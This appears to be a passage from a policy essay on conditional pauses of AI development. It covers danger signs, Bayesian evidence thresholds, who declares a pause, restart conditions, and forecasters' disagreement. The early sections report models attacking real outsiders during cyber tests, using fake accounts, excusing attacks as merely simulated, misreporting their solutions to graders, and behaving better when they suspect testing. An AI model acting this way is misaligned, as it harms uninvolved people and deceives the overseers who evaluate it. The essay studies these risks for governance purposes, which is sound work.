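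An improvement from one model to the next is hard to interpret for the same reason. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 in tests, and that Anthropic and AISI disagreed about why. The cause could be better training or greater awareness of being tested.

Testers can also dismiss a real warning as an error. When peralice's graders flagged Fable 5.2 for cheating, the flags at first looked like grading bugs, but a closer look showed that the model had misdescribed its own solutions.

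Another excuse for a bad result is that the model thought the people it was harming were simulated. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that in simulations, Mythos 5 often justified its attacks with invalid arguments that its targets weren't real. It also often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. The paper recommends treating such behavior as important evidence of a failure even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. A rule that excused it would miss more real dangers, because a model can nearly always find some reason to think that a test is only a test.

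### Real incidents

An incident in the real world is harder to dismiss than one in a simulation, but the parties still have to define which incidents count. In July 2026, during AISI's cybersecurity tests, models acted against real people who had nothing to do with the tests. AISI (2026) called this a serious incident, although it caused no real-world harm. By that standard, an incident counts if an AI system takes an unauthorized action that affects outsiders. If the rule also required $10 billion in damage, the July incident would not count, and developers would not have to pause until after a disaster.

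The rule must also specify how far the circumstances excuse the model. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reports that AISI had deliberately given the models internet access and turned off some safeguards, and that it accepted its choices had partly enabled the behavior. An optimist could blame the testers, but a pessimist could answer that customers also give AI systems internet access and sometimes set them up incorrectly.

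Even the rate of incidents can be disputed, because it depends on which runs are counted. AISI found unsanctioned actions against real people or organizations in 10 of the 122 runs it reviewed, or about 8%, but those runs involved several models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers only Mythos 5 and reports such actions in nine of 43 runs, or about 21%. If the threshold were 10%, developers would have to pause under the second count but not the first. A threshold based on the number of incidents would be no easier to interpret, because a more widely used model will probably cause more incidents even if it is no more dangerous.

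Incidents appear later than other kinds of danger sign, and developers may take months to notice them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of roughly 141,000 test transcripts that found three cases of Claude models gaining access to real companies' systems. The search missed a fourth case from January 2026, which Anthropic discovered only in August. The company then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious.

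Still, an incident can make an organization stop. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests after July until it had made three changes, including live monitoring, as AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains.

### How much of AI research is automatic

The Institute for Security and Technology expects recursive self-improvement to develop through many improvements that build on one another, without a single breakthrough. A rule based on it therefore has to set a threshold within a gradual process. In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, written for the institute, Jackson asks how to distinguish routine AI development from true recursive self-improvement, and which configurations need stronger safeguards.

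An article on a Chinese business site, Huxiu's *当AI开始自己造自己* (2026) ("When AI starts building itself"), proposes five levels.

| What AI does | What the rule requires |
|---|---|
| Gives ordinary help with research | Nothing extra |
| Improves a system toward a fixed goal | Isolation and records |
| Forms its own hypotheses and changes the system's structure | Limits on resources and access, and outside tests |
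| Carries out most of the research process | A special license and continuous audits |
| Improves itself fully, without relying on people | A ban on unsupervised development, with the strictest security and joint international evaluation for any experiment |

Anthropic's published figures would place the company on different levels. In an April 2026 project, Claude agents designed every experiment themselves, although people chose the problem and how to score the results. This fits the third level. By May, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's codebase. That might count as most of the research process, in which case Anthropic would need a special license. But AI leads only 26% of the company's AI research and development, according to *How to govern self-improving AI* (Ginns, Preston and Murray, 2026). On that measure, Anthropic would still be at the third level.

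Measures of speed vary as well. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical Anthropic engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024, but Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a March poll of 130 of its research employees, the median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would without AI. The company thought the true figure was somewhat lower. METR (2026) had criticized an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample and how it framed its questions, and noted that people struggle to estimate such effects accurately.

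For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR staff worked at the company for over eleven weeks and measured how fast its models were improving. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analyzing the data gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

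A trigger set at three times the old speed would therefore go off if it used lines of code or the employees' estimates, but not if it used METR's central figure. These numbers measure different things, and employees who work four times as fast don't necessarily improve models four times as fast, because their experiments still need computing power. A trigger set at twice the old speed would fall inside METR's confidence interval, so METR couldn't tell, even after this long investigation, whether Anthropic had reached it. Outsiders can't easily check the conclusion, since Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

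This kind of dispute has already happened. In August 2026 Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says that the private version of the same report put the central estimate just below two and called a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considered it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold in July, but agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low. An early warning should come before the danger, but someone who doesn't want to pause can cite the low risk as a reason to ignore the threshold.

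People also read METR's estimate in different ways. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes that "we are running out of time". *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) connects the estimate to the promises of an AI boom and notes that it appeared shortly before Anthropic sold shares to the public. Neither reading follows from the number alone. *The AI doomsday fear hidden in self-improving AI* (Scribner, 2026) explains that reaching recursive self-improvement isn't dangerous by itself. Safety researchers fear it in combination with a loss of human control.

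### Early signs and clear signs

The earliest signs are usually the hardest to interpret, but waiting for the clearest ones may mean pausing too late. A rule can combine signs, for example by pausing development when a model reaches a dangerous capability unless tests of its behavior are reassuring. This would cause fewer false alarms than pausing for the capability alone, which should appeal to people who favor speed. But it relies on good behavior in tests, which is weak evidence if the model detects signs that it is being tested. Pausing when *any* of the signs appeared would miss less danger but cause more unnecessary pauses.

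| Sign | What it shows | How early it comes | How it can miss danger | How it can give a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capability in a test | What a model could do if someone misused it or it escaped control | Often before release | Testers don't bring out the full ability, or their hardest test is too easy | The ability does more good than harm, or works only in the test |
| Misaligned behavior in a test | A model acting against its developers' intentions | Often before release | The model behaves better because it suspects a test | The fault is minor, or the test is badly designed |
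| Real incident | A failure that affected people outside the test or task | After the event, sometimes by months | Nobody notices, or the first serious incident is the catastrophe | A mistake in the setup caused it, or wider use raised the count |
| Automation of AI research | How quickly stronger systems may arrive | Possibly before those systems exist, but with less time to react as research speeds up | The company withholds data, or benchmarks understate progress | Research speeds up but the resulting systems are safe, or the measure exaggerates the speed |

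## How strong must the sign be, and who declares it?

Whichever danger sign a rule names, the test result has to persuade two parties who start with very different estimates of the risk. A skeptic who puts the risk at 5% must come to favor a pause if the sign appears, and a worried party who puts it at 40% must come to favor going ahead if it doesn't. Otherwise one of them will oppose the rule as soon as it takes effect.

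### Moving both parties across the break-even risk

Bayes' rule determines how far evidence should change an estimate. To update its odds that AI is dangerous, a party multiplies its odds before the test by the *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability of the test result if AI is dangerous divided by its probability if AI is safe.

The sign in the original example has a likelihood ratio of 80% ÷ 10%, or 8. It turns the skeptic's odds of 1 to 19 into 8 to 19, or about 30%. A clean result has a ratio of 20% ÷ 90%, or about 0.22, which turns the worried party's odds of 2 to 3 into about 0.44 to 3, or about 13%. Both estimates cross the 20% break-even risk.

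A weaker test can leave both parties' decisions unchanged. If the hit rate is only 40% and the false-alarm rate is still 10%, the sign raises the skeptic's estimate to only about 17%, and its absence lowers the worried party's to only about 31%. The skeptic would still want to go ahead if the sign appeared, and the worried party would still want to pause if it didn't.

To find the weakest sign that would move the skeptic, divide the break-even odds by the skeptic's own odds:

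(1/4) ÷ (1/19) = 4.75.

The sign must therefore be at least 4.75 times as likely to appear if AI is dangerous as if it is safe. By the same method, a clean result must be at least 2.67 times as likely if AI is safe as if it is dangerous. The table adds other starting estimates, all with a break-even risk of 20%.

| Starting estimate | Result that must change the party's mind | Smallest ratio that does so | What this requires of the test |
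|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Sign appears | 24.75 | At most 3% false alarms, if the hit rate is 80% |
| 5% | Sign appears | 4.75 | At most 17% false alarms, if the hit rate is 80% |
| 40% | Sign doesn't appear | 2.67 | At least a 66% hit rate, if the false-alarm rate is 10% |
| 70% | Sign doesn't appear | 9.33 | At least a 90% hit rate, if the false-alarm rate is 10% |

A test can easily satisfy one party but not the other. Suppose a strict test catches 40% of dangerous systems and wrongly flags only 1% of safe ones. An alarm would raise the skeptic's estimate to about 68%, but a clean result would leave the worried party's at about 29%. If a more sensitive test caught 99% of dangerous systems but wrongly flagged 40% of safe ones, a clean result would lower the worried party's estimate to about 1%, but an alarm would raise the skeptic's to only about 12%.

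Many current tests of dangerous capabilities resemble the sensitive one. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reports a proposal by the researcher Luca Righetti for making them more persuasive. Testers would first imagine a result that would clearly convince policymakers, such as one from a randomized trial of whether non-experts could make a biological weapon, and then work backward to a test they could run. In the example, this means reducing false alarms until an alarm is strong enough evidence to convince the skeptic.

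Repeating a weak test also helps if the results are independent. With the 40% hit rate, two alarms in a row would raise the skeptic's estimate to about 46%, and three clean results would lower the worried party's to about 16%. But if three tests produced exactly one alarm, the skeptic would be at about 9% and the worried party at about 54%, and they would still disagree about what to do. That result would occur 43% of the time if AI were dangerous and 24% of the time if it were safe. Real tests would probably resolve less of the disagreement, because a model that hides an ability from one test may well hide it from the next.

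### How statisticians monitor clinical trials

Medical researchers face a similar problem when deciding whether to stop a trial early. If the results don't convince doctors who doubted the treatment, stopping the trial may not change what they prescribe. *Bayesian Approaches to Randomized Trials* (Spiegelhalter, Freedman and Parmar, 1994) proposes judging the results from two imaginary points of view.

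Each point of view is a *prior*, meaning the probabilities someone assigns before seeing the data. The *skeptical prior* belongs to someone who thinks the new treatment probably makes little difference, and sees only a 5% chance that the benefit is as large as the one the trial was designed to detect. The *enthusiastic prior* belongs to someone who expects that large benefit, and sees only a 5% chance that the treatment is useless or harmful. The people monitoring the trial ask whether results that suggest an effect would convince the skeptic, or whether results that suggest little or no effect would change the enthusiast's mind.

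Spiegelhalter and colleagues applied this method to a British trial of misonidazole, a drug that researchers hoped would make radiotherapy work better against head and neck cancer. The drug caused nerve damage more often than expected, so doctors decided it was worth using only if it raised the share of patients whose tumor was still under control after two years from 25% to 40%. By September 1981, patients taking it were doing slightly worse than the others. The enthusiast would have started with about a 44% chance that the drug was good enough, and these results would have cut that to 1.6%, so even the drug's strongest supporters should have given up. The Medical Research Council ended the trial without using this method.

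Another trial gave patients two drugs, levamisole and 5-fluorouracil, after surgery for bowel cancer. To justify their side effects and cost, the drugs had to reduce the death rate by at least 25%. The results raised the skeptic's probability that the drugs did any good from 50% to 98.5%, but raised the probability that they achieved the 25% reduction only from about 6% to 35%. Spiegelhalter and colleagues thought the trial might have continued, and noted that the treatment had not become accepted in Europe.

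The same could happen with a danger sign. An AI skeptic may agree that the sign is real and worrying but still think the risk is too low to justify a pause.

Asking people in advance what would change their minds makes this outcome easier to foresee. In another cancer trial, researchers asked nine doctors how much improvement they expected from a new form of radiotherapy and how much they would require before preferring it. Two doctors' expectations didn't overlap at all, and the improvement the doctors required ranged from 10 to 20 percentage points. The parties to a conditional pause could similarly record their estimates and break-even risks before the tests begin.

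They would also have to decide how skeptical a person the evidence must convince. In a typical trial, the skeptical prior has the same weight as data from a quarter of the planned trial showing no difference, and enough good results can outweigh it. But someone who puts the risk from AI at 0.1% would want to pause only after a sign that was about 250 times as likely if AI were dangerous as if it were safe. A rule that required such strong evidence would probably miss too many dangers to satisfy the worried party. The negotiators would have to choose a range of reasonable opinion and accept that some people outside it will object.

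Later researchers have built both points of view into trial designs. One design in *Bayesian adaptive design for pediatric clinical trials* allows a trial to stop early for success, judged using the skeptical prior, or for futility, judged using the enthusiastic one. If neither happens, the trial continues. An AI rule can also allow time for more evidence, but the starting rule then determines whether developers go ahead in the meantime.

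### False alarms and misses

Lowering a trigger's threshold catches more dangerous systems but also stops more safe ones. In the example, missing a dangerous system loses 80 points and stopping a safe one loses 20.

Both parties accept these values but disagree about which error is more likely. With the original test, the skeptic expects to lose 1.9 points to false alarms and 0.8 to misses, while the worried party expects to lose 1.2 to false alarms and 6.4 to misses.

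Suppose the test produces a score, and dangerous systems tend to score higher than safe ones. Suppose also that both groups' scores follow bell curves of the same width, and that the original threshold gives the earlier figures of 80% and 10%. The next table shows the threshold each party would choose for itself.

| Threshold | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Value to the skeptic | Value to the worried party |
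|---|---|---|---|---|
| The skeptic's choice | 62.8% | 3.6% | 96.8 | 79.7 |
| Original | 80% | 10% | 96.3 | 84.4 |
| The worried party's choice | 93.6% | 27.4% | 93.5 | 86.7 |

Each party would reject the rule at the other's favorite threshold, because the worried party could get 80 from an immediate pause instead and the skeptic could get 95 by going ahead. Both would accept many thresholds between those two favorites, from one with a hit rate of about 64% and 4% false alarms to one with a hit rate of about 89% and 19% false alarms.

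The two errors also harm different people. A false alarm keeps sick people waiting for treatments, and a company that pauses might lose "millions or even billions of dollars in revenue", according to *Coordinated Pausing*. A miss could harm everyone, including people who had no part in the decision.

If a company counted only a quarter of the harm from a miss, its break-even risk would be 50% instead of 20%. If it put the risk at 5% before seeing the sign, it would want to pause only if the sign had a likelihood ratio of at least 19. A company that chooses its own trigger may therefore set the threshold too high for everyone else, even if it estimates the risk honestly.

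### Automatic triggers and human judgment

An automatic trigger starts a pause when a measurement reaches a fixed number. This leaves less room for argument when billions of dollars are at stake, but someone has to choose the number before seeing the system, and developers can work around the trigger. *Coordinated Pausing* warns that companies may, intentionally or not, run tests in ways that keep their models below the threshold. It also warns that a company that has fallen behind may want to trigger a pause to catch up.

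A human judge can consider evidence that nobody foresaw and dismiss an obvious false alarm. If a judge dismissed half of the false alarms and none of the real ones, the original rule would be worth about 97 to the skeptic and 85 to the worried party, slightly more than before. But if the judge dismissed a quarter of all alarms, real and false alike, the worried party would value the rule at only 78.3 and refuse it. It would accept the rule only if that share were no more than about 18%.

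A rule can combine the two approaches by requiring an automatic pause first and a judgment afterward. Under its safety framework, for example, Meta promises that if a model appears to make a catastrophic scenario uniquely possible, it will pause development while it investigates whether other barriers would still prevent the catastrophe. Meta would judge the results of that investigation itself. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored Meta's policy on halting development at 50%. It praised the clear commitment but called for more detail on how development would stop and when Meta would withdraw a model that people were already using.

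In June 2026, the US Commerce Department used its own discretion to restrict exports of Anthropic's most capable models. Anthropic could comply only by disabling them for everyone, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t*. The company said that people could already reproduce the vulnerability in question with rival systems.

The restart came in stages. Albergotti and Smith (2026), in *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*, reported the first stage on June 26. Miller (2026), in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, reported four days later that the department had lifted the restrictions after a review. A government with this power can act quickly on unexpected evidence, but without published criteria, a skeptic can't estimate how often it will raise false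 alarms.

### Who should judge?

Scholefield and colleagues propose a Conditional AI Safety Treaty that would give the decision to AI safety institutes, the public bodies that several governments have set up to test advanced AI. The institutes would set a threshold of computing power above which every model would need an audit. The institutes or other public bodies would test these models during development, with access to at least some of the models' inner workings. If the institutes found that a model posed an unacceptable risk, the treaty's signatories would have to make sure its development paused. To be effective, the treaty would need both the United States and China to join.

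A public institute doesn't lose sales when it declares a danger, so it should be a more neutral judge than a company. But Scholefield and colleagues don't explain what happens if an institute is unsure. They write that the institutes "should be convinced" that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, yet they require a pause only if the institutes "determine" that it does.

This gap could matter a lot, because the UK's institute has said that its tests can't certify a system as safe. Developers might have to pause almost every model above the threshold if they had to convince the institutes, but they could continue with every model that was hard to assess if the institutes had to prove danger. These two readings correspond to the two starting rules.

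The proposals that Scholefield and colleagues review differ on who has the burden of proof. Righetti assumes that policymakers will have to prove that a model is dangerous. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil want developers to provide "affirmative evidence of safety", as companies do in other high-risk industries, but admit that developers can't yet fully explain how their systems reach conclusions.

The institutes would also have to trust one another, because each may have the access and security clearance to test only models developed in its own country. If Chinese officials thought the American institute would miss half of the dangers it claimed to catch, they would treat its 80% hit rate as 40%. A clean result would then not reassure them if they had initially put the chance that the model was dangerous at 40%.

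METR's work in 2026 shows what an outside reviewer can contribute without the power to order a pause. In February, Anthropic published a risk report arguing that its model Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Most of the company's tests of the model's autonomy had become too easy to be informative, so the argument relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

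METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that this evidence did not adequately support the conclusion. The most important survey question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest available answer was "<50% chance", so employees who thought the chance was 1% would have given the same answer as those who thought it was 49%.

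Five of the 16 employees first gave higher answers. Anthropic followed up with them and reported that none of the 16 thought the model met the threshold, although one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR saw no sign of strong pressure in the follow-ups, but noted that following up only with these five could bias the results toward low risk. It also objected that AI could dramatically speed up research before it could replace every researcher.

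METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. Its own tests supported that conclusion, and people had been using the model for months without any credible report that it had automated a dangerous field of research. A reviewer can therefore reject a company's argument and still accept its conclusion, and a pass-or-fail verdict would not show both judgments.

METR's role was also limited. Anthropic could veto publication of the review, although it didn't ask for any redactions, and METR aims to end this arrangement. The review appeared in May, long after the model's release. METR staff had closer access later in the year, but they still couldn't stop development.

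### What would end a pause?

A skeptic might accept the trigger and the judge but still fear that a pause would never end. Suppose the skeptic values a temporary pause at 80 and a permanent one at 30. After the sign appears, the skeptic puts the risk at about 30% and values going ahead at about 70. If the chance that the pause becomes permanent is above about 19%, the skeptic would rather go ahead. A vague restart condition can therefore make the skeptic reject an otherwise acceptable rule.

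International law partly supports this fear. If a treaty says nothing about how it ends, it generally lasts until all the parties agree to end it, so a single country could keep a pause in force. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) studied possible restart conditions and looked at earlier treaties on weapons and the environment. None specified what would show that the treaty had achieved its purpose and could end. Most explained only how a country could leave. Countries do leave, though. The United States withdrew in 2002 from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which had no end date.

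Finke grades the possible conditions by how accurately they reflect the danger, how easily countries can verify them, how much national sovereignty they preserve, and how well similar conditions have worked before.

| What would relax the limits | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the consent of all parties | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| A fixed date | Low | High | Medium | High |
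| A period without AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A joint global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |

The grades are Finke's own judgments, and "medium" seems a generous grade for the accuracy of a period without incidents. Finke acknowledges that safe experience with limited systems may reveal little about stronger ones. Someone who wanted the pause to continue could also cause an incident on purpose.

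A fixed date is easy to verify, but it has no connection to the danger. Finke adds that companies expecting the limits to end could spend the pause preparing to speed up.

Progress in safety is the most relevant condition for ending a pause, but it is hard to measure. In one experiment that Finke describes, testers spent 3,000 hours trying to make an AI system produce harmful content. None succeeded on all ten test cases, but several people did within five days when the researchers opened the challenge to the public. A restart condition that relied on the first result would have ended the pause too early, so a restart condition must specify who does the testing and how long they have.

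Restarting also requires stronger evidence than a clean result on the test that caused the pause. When the sign appears, the worried party's estimate rises to about 84% and the skeptic's to 30%. One clean result on a repeat of the test would lower these to about 54% and 9%, so only the skeptic would want to restart. Even a second independent clean result would leave the worried party at about 21%, just above its break-even risk. If developers had changed the system, the original sign would count for less, but they might also have trained the system to pass that test. *Coordinated Pausing* therefore suggests requiring harder and more varied tests before work resumes.

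The evidence needed to end a pause depends on what caused it. If a model gives useful advice about weapons, developers can restart once they have the protections that Karnofsky describes. If the danger is that people might lose control of AI, researchers don't yet agree on what would show that they had solved the problem. The Future of Life Institute's proposed prohibition relies partly on scientific consensus, but a skeptic could reasonably worry that a determined minority could always deny that one existed.

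Finke proposes that countries agree on a deadline first and the evidence later. Countries would limit computing power for five years while a new organization worked out conditions for raising the limit. The conditions would have to cover misuse, loss of control and severe harm to society. If the countries couldn't agree on them in time, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. A country could also withdraw with four months' notice in extraordinary circumstances, mainly if a country outside the agreement was about to catch up. Four months is roughly how long the fastest-built major AI data center took to construct.

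This plan protects the skeptic against an endless pause, but the limits could expire while the danger remained. At an estimate of 84%, the worried party would value going ahead at only 16. A compromise would set a deadline for the judge's decision instead of for the pause. By that date, the judge would have to compare the evidence with published criteria and either allow a limited restart or explain which criterion developers had not met. The skeptic would know what could end the pause and when the judge would next consider ending it, but would have to accept that the judge might refuse a restart.

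## Would the agreed evidence change anyone's mind?

The calculations so far assume that people update their estimates by Bayes' rule, and mostly assume that they agree on how accurate the test is. Researchers have looked for evidence that would bring real opponents in the AI debate closer together, and have found very little.

### Eight weeks of argument

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a forecasting tournament on threats to humanity for specialists and "superforecasters", generalists with excellent records on short-term questions. The median AI specialist put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that although participants had incentives to share their best arguments, neither side materially changed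 the other's views in four months of discussion.

Some readers suspected that the participants hadn't engaged enough with each other. The institute therefore ran a smaller project in April and May 2023, described by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. The eleven "skeptics", nine of them superforecasters, had all put the risk of extinction below 1% in the tournament. The eleven "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject well. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. They argued on an online forum and in video calls, where they had to summarize each other's views.

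The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

| Estimated risk | Skeptics before | Skeptics after | Concerned before | Concerned after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.10% | 0.12% | 25% | 20% |
| Mean | 0.54% | 0.46% | 28.4% | 23.8% |
| Highest | 3% | 2% | 65% | 55% |
| Lowest | 0.0000001% | 0.0001% | 4% | 2.4% |

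Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs. But three of the six did so because governments and the public had begun to take the risk seriously, not because of anything the skeptics said. One of them went from 60% to 30% partly for this reason. So an estimate of the risk includes a guess about how people will respond to warnings. Someone who comes to trust a conditional pause should lower their estimate, even if AI looks no safer.

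In a survey at the end, each group could describe the other's best arguments roughly as the other group would, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap.

### How much would a test result settle?

The participants also searched for "cruxes", questions with answers due by 2030 that would change people's estimates of the long-term risk. They and the organizers proposed about 250 and made forecasts on the best 33. For each question, participants estimated how likely the event was and how high the risk would be if it happened. The researchers then calculated what each person's risk estimate should be if it didn't.

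They scored the questions in two ways. "Value of information" measured how much a person expected the answer to change their own estimate. Earlier sections use the term differently, to mean how much evidence improves a decision. "Value of discrimination" measured how much the answer was expected to narrow or widen the gap between two people's estimates.

For at least half the people in each group, some question was at least 5–10% as informative as learning for certain whether AI would cause a catastrophe. Rosenberg and colleagues give two examples. A concerned participant who puts the risk of catastrophe at 25% sees a 20% chance of a reassuring event that would lower their estimate to 6.2%. Without that event, their estimate would rise to 29.7%. A skeptic who puts the risk at 1% sees a 20% chance of a worrying event that would raise their estimate to 3.37%. Without it, their estimate would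 fall to 0.41%.

With the break-even risk of 20% from the original example, the concerned participant would switch from pausing to going ahead if the reassuring event happened. The skeptic would go ahead whether or not it happened, even though the question is more informative to them.

Some alarming events may not change a person's estimate at all. In an example from the Forecasting Research Institute's data notes, a person whose estimate is 3% sees a 15% chance of a cyberattack that kills or injures at least 100 people before 2030. Their estimate would still be 3% if the attack happened, so the question of whether it will happen has no value of information for them.

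One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. This is close to the trigger that the anonymous researcher proposed later in 2023. On average, learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical skeptic and a typical concerned participant from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, a reduction of roughly 5%.

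Despite this small average, skeptics could still change their minds substantially if METR found these abilities. The score weights each change of mind by how likely it is, so an event that would greatly change skeptics' minds scores low if they hardly expect it. The researchers call such events "red flags" and did not focus on them, but a danger sign could well be one. Skeptics also can't expect to change their minds much without contradicting their current estimates. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can consistently see at most a 10% chance of later putting it above 1%.

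Even so, the original test would do little to change the median skeptic's mind. If the danger sign appeared, the median concerned participant's estimate would rise from 20% to about 67%, but the median skeptic's would rise only from 0.12% to just under 1%. For the skeptic's estimate to reach a break-even risk of 20%, the sign would have to be about 208 times as likely if AI is dangerous as if it is safe.

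But some skeptics may have a much lower break-even risk. One wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Another thought that the policy response to a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying should be the same as to a 25% chance. If the median skeptic's break-even risk were 1%, a sign 8.4 times as likely in the dangerous case would be enough, and the sign in the example is 8 times as likely. The researchers didn't measure break-even risks, so we can't tell how many skeptics would have refused a conditional pause.

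The two groups also wanted different kinds of evidence. The most useful questions for the concerned participants tended to be about alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as intended, while those for the skeptics tended to be about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power in harmful ways. Progress in many other AI capabilities would do little to change participants' minds.

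A rule could use this difference. Skeptics have to be persuaded to begin a pause, so the trigger could be a demonstration of the kind that would worry them. Restarting could depend on progress in alignment, because concerned people have to be persuaded to end the pause.

Another highly informative question for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is mainly because people would assume their peers had seen surprising new information. If so, skeptics might take a danger sign more seriously when another skeptic confirms it.

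### Different expectations about how the world changes

The groups agreed more about the distant future. Each gave about a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform humans at more than 95% of economically relevant mental tasks. The skeptics' median estimate was a 30% chance that the next thousand years would bring at least one of several bad outcomes, including extinction, the loss of half the population and very low well-being. The concerned group's median was 40%. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) highlights this as a surprising point of agreement.

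The concerned group's median forecast for when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the skeptics' was 2450.

A conditional pause suits people who disagree about when AI will become dangerous, because those who expect the danger in the distant future can promise to stop when it comes. But the thousand-year question covered milder outcomes than the main question, so the two groups may still disagree about whether AI will ever cause extinction.

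Rosenberg and colleagues trace much of the dispute to general views about the world. Skeptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, which makes rapid extinction unlikely. The concerned group started from the observation that more intelligent species, such as humans, have often driven less intelligent ones to extinction. They also put more trust in theoretical arguments with many steps.

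Readers who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary disagreed about how to interpret this last difference. One suggested that people who predict a break with history need longer arguments than people who can point to the past, because they have to explain why the break will happen. Another replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and took the failure to persuade people with good forecasting records as a strong sign that the case for extinction risk wasn't good enough.

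The researchers could not trace most of the disagreement to questions that would be settled by 2030. They said that motives unrelated to evidence might also play a part, as when moral judgments shape factual beliefs.

The 22 participants were chosen because they disagreed strongly, so the gap between them is wider than it would be between most negotiators. The researchers also asked about only one event at a time, and several danger signs appearing together might narrow the gap by much more than 5%.

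### Forecasters underestimated AI progress

Some of the forecasts from the 2022 tournament can now be checked. According to You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, a September 2025 follow-up found that both specialists and superforecasters had greatly underestimated AI's progress. The superforecasters had given only a 9.7% chance to benchmark results that AI systems later achieved.

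AI won its first gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025, earlier than specialists or superforecasters had expected. The specialists had forecast 2030 and the superforecasters 2035.

This is unlikely to settle the argument about risk, because participants in the 2023 project didn't treat progress in most capabilities as strong evidence about it. A skeptic can admit to being wrong about how fast AI would progress and still think it would be very hard for AI to kill everyone. But the skeptics' low risk estimates partly depended on the assumption that the world changes slowly, and a ten-year error about the Olympiad is a reason to be less confident in that assumption.

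The Forecasting Research Institute asks, but does not answer, whether people should trust the long-run estimates of whichever group turns out to be more accurate about 2030.

### When the same result means different things

Rosenberg and colleagues suspect that participants imagined different events when they answered the same question. When asked whether an AI will resist being shut down, for example, someone who expects AI to be dangerous may picture a system that defies powerful governments, while someone who doesn't may picture a harmless incident that only technically counts as resistance.

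If two people agree on how evidence relates to the truth, enough evidence will normally bring their estimates together, however far apart they start. But in a 2016 paper, *Fragility of Asymptotic Agreement under Bayesian Learning*, the economists Daron Acemoglu, Victor Chernozhukov and Muhamet Yildiz showed that people who are even slightly uncertain about how to interpret the evidence can still disagree substantially after seeing an unlimited amount of it.

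Suppose, with invented numbers, that testers run thousands of tests and the danger sign appears in 30% of them. The skeptic at 5% expects a dangerous AI to show the sign almost every time, so 30% looks more like the result of a badly designed test. The skeptic therefore gives that result a 10% chance if AI is dangerous and a 20% chance if it is safe. The worried party at 40% expects a dangerous AI to hide its behavior in most tests, and gives the same result a 20% chance if AI is dangerous and a 2% chance if it is safe.

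After the result, the skeptic's estimate falls to about 2.6% and the worried party's rises to about 87%. Both have followed Bayes' rule. More tests of the same kind would only give a more exact measurement of the 30% figure, which nobody disputes.

It would help more to check the test's accuracy by running it on models that researchers have deliberately trained to misbehave in secret, and on models that both parties consider harmless. This would give the parties some shared evidence of how often the test catches misbehaving models and how often it wrongly flags harmless ones, provided that the deliberately trained models resemble the ones they are worried about.

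### Waiting to persuade

Disagreement can also delay the bargain. In *Waiting to Persuade* (2004), Yildiz modeled two negotiators who are each too optimistic about their own bargaining power but learn about it as the talks continue. If they are patient enough and expect to learn along the way, they may wait a long time to settle, because each thinks events will soon persuade the other to accept less. If they expect to learn very slowly, they settle immediately despite their optimism.

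The parties in the original example are in a similar position. Each expects the test to move the other's estimate toward its own, so each may hope for a better deal once the results are in.

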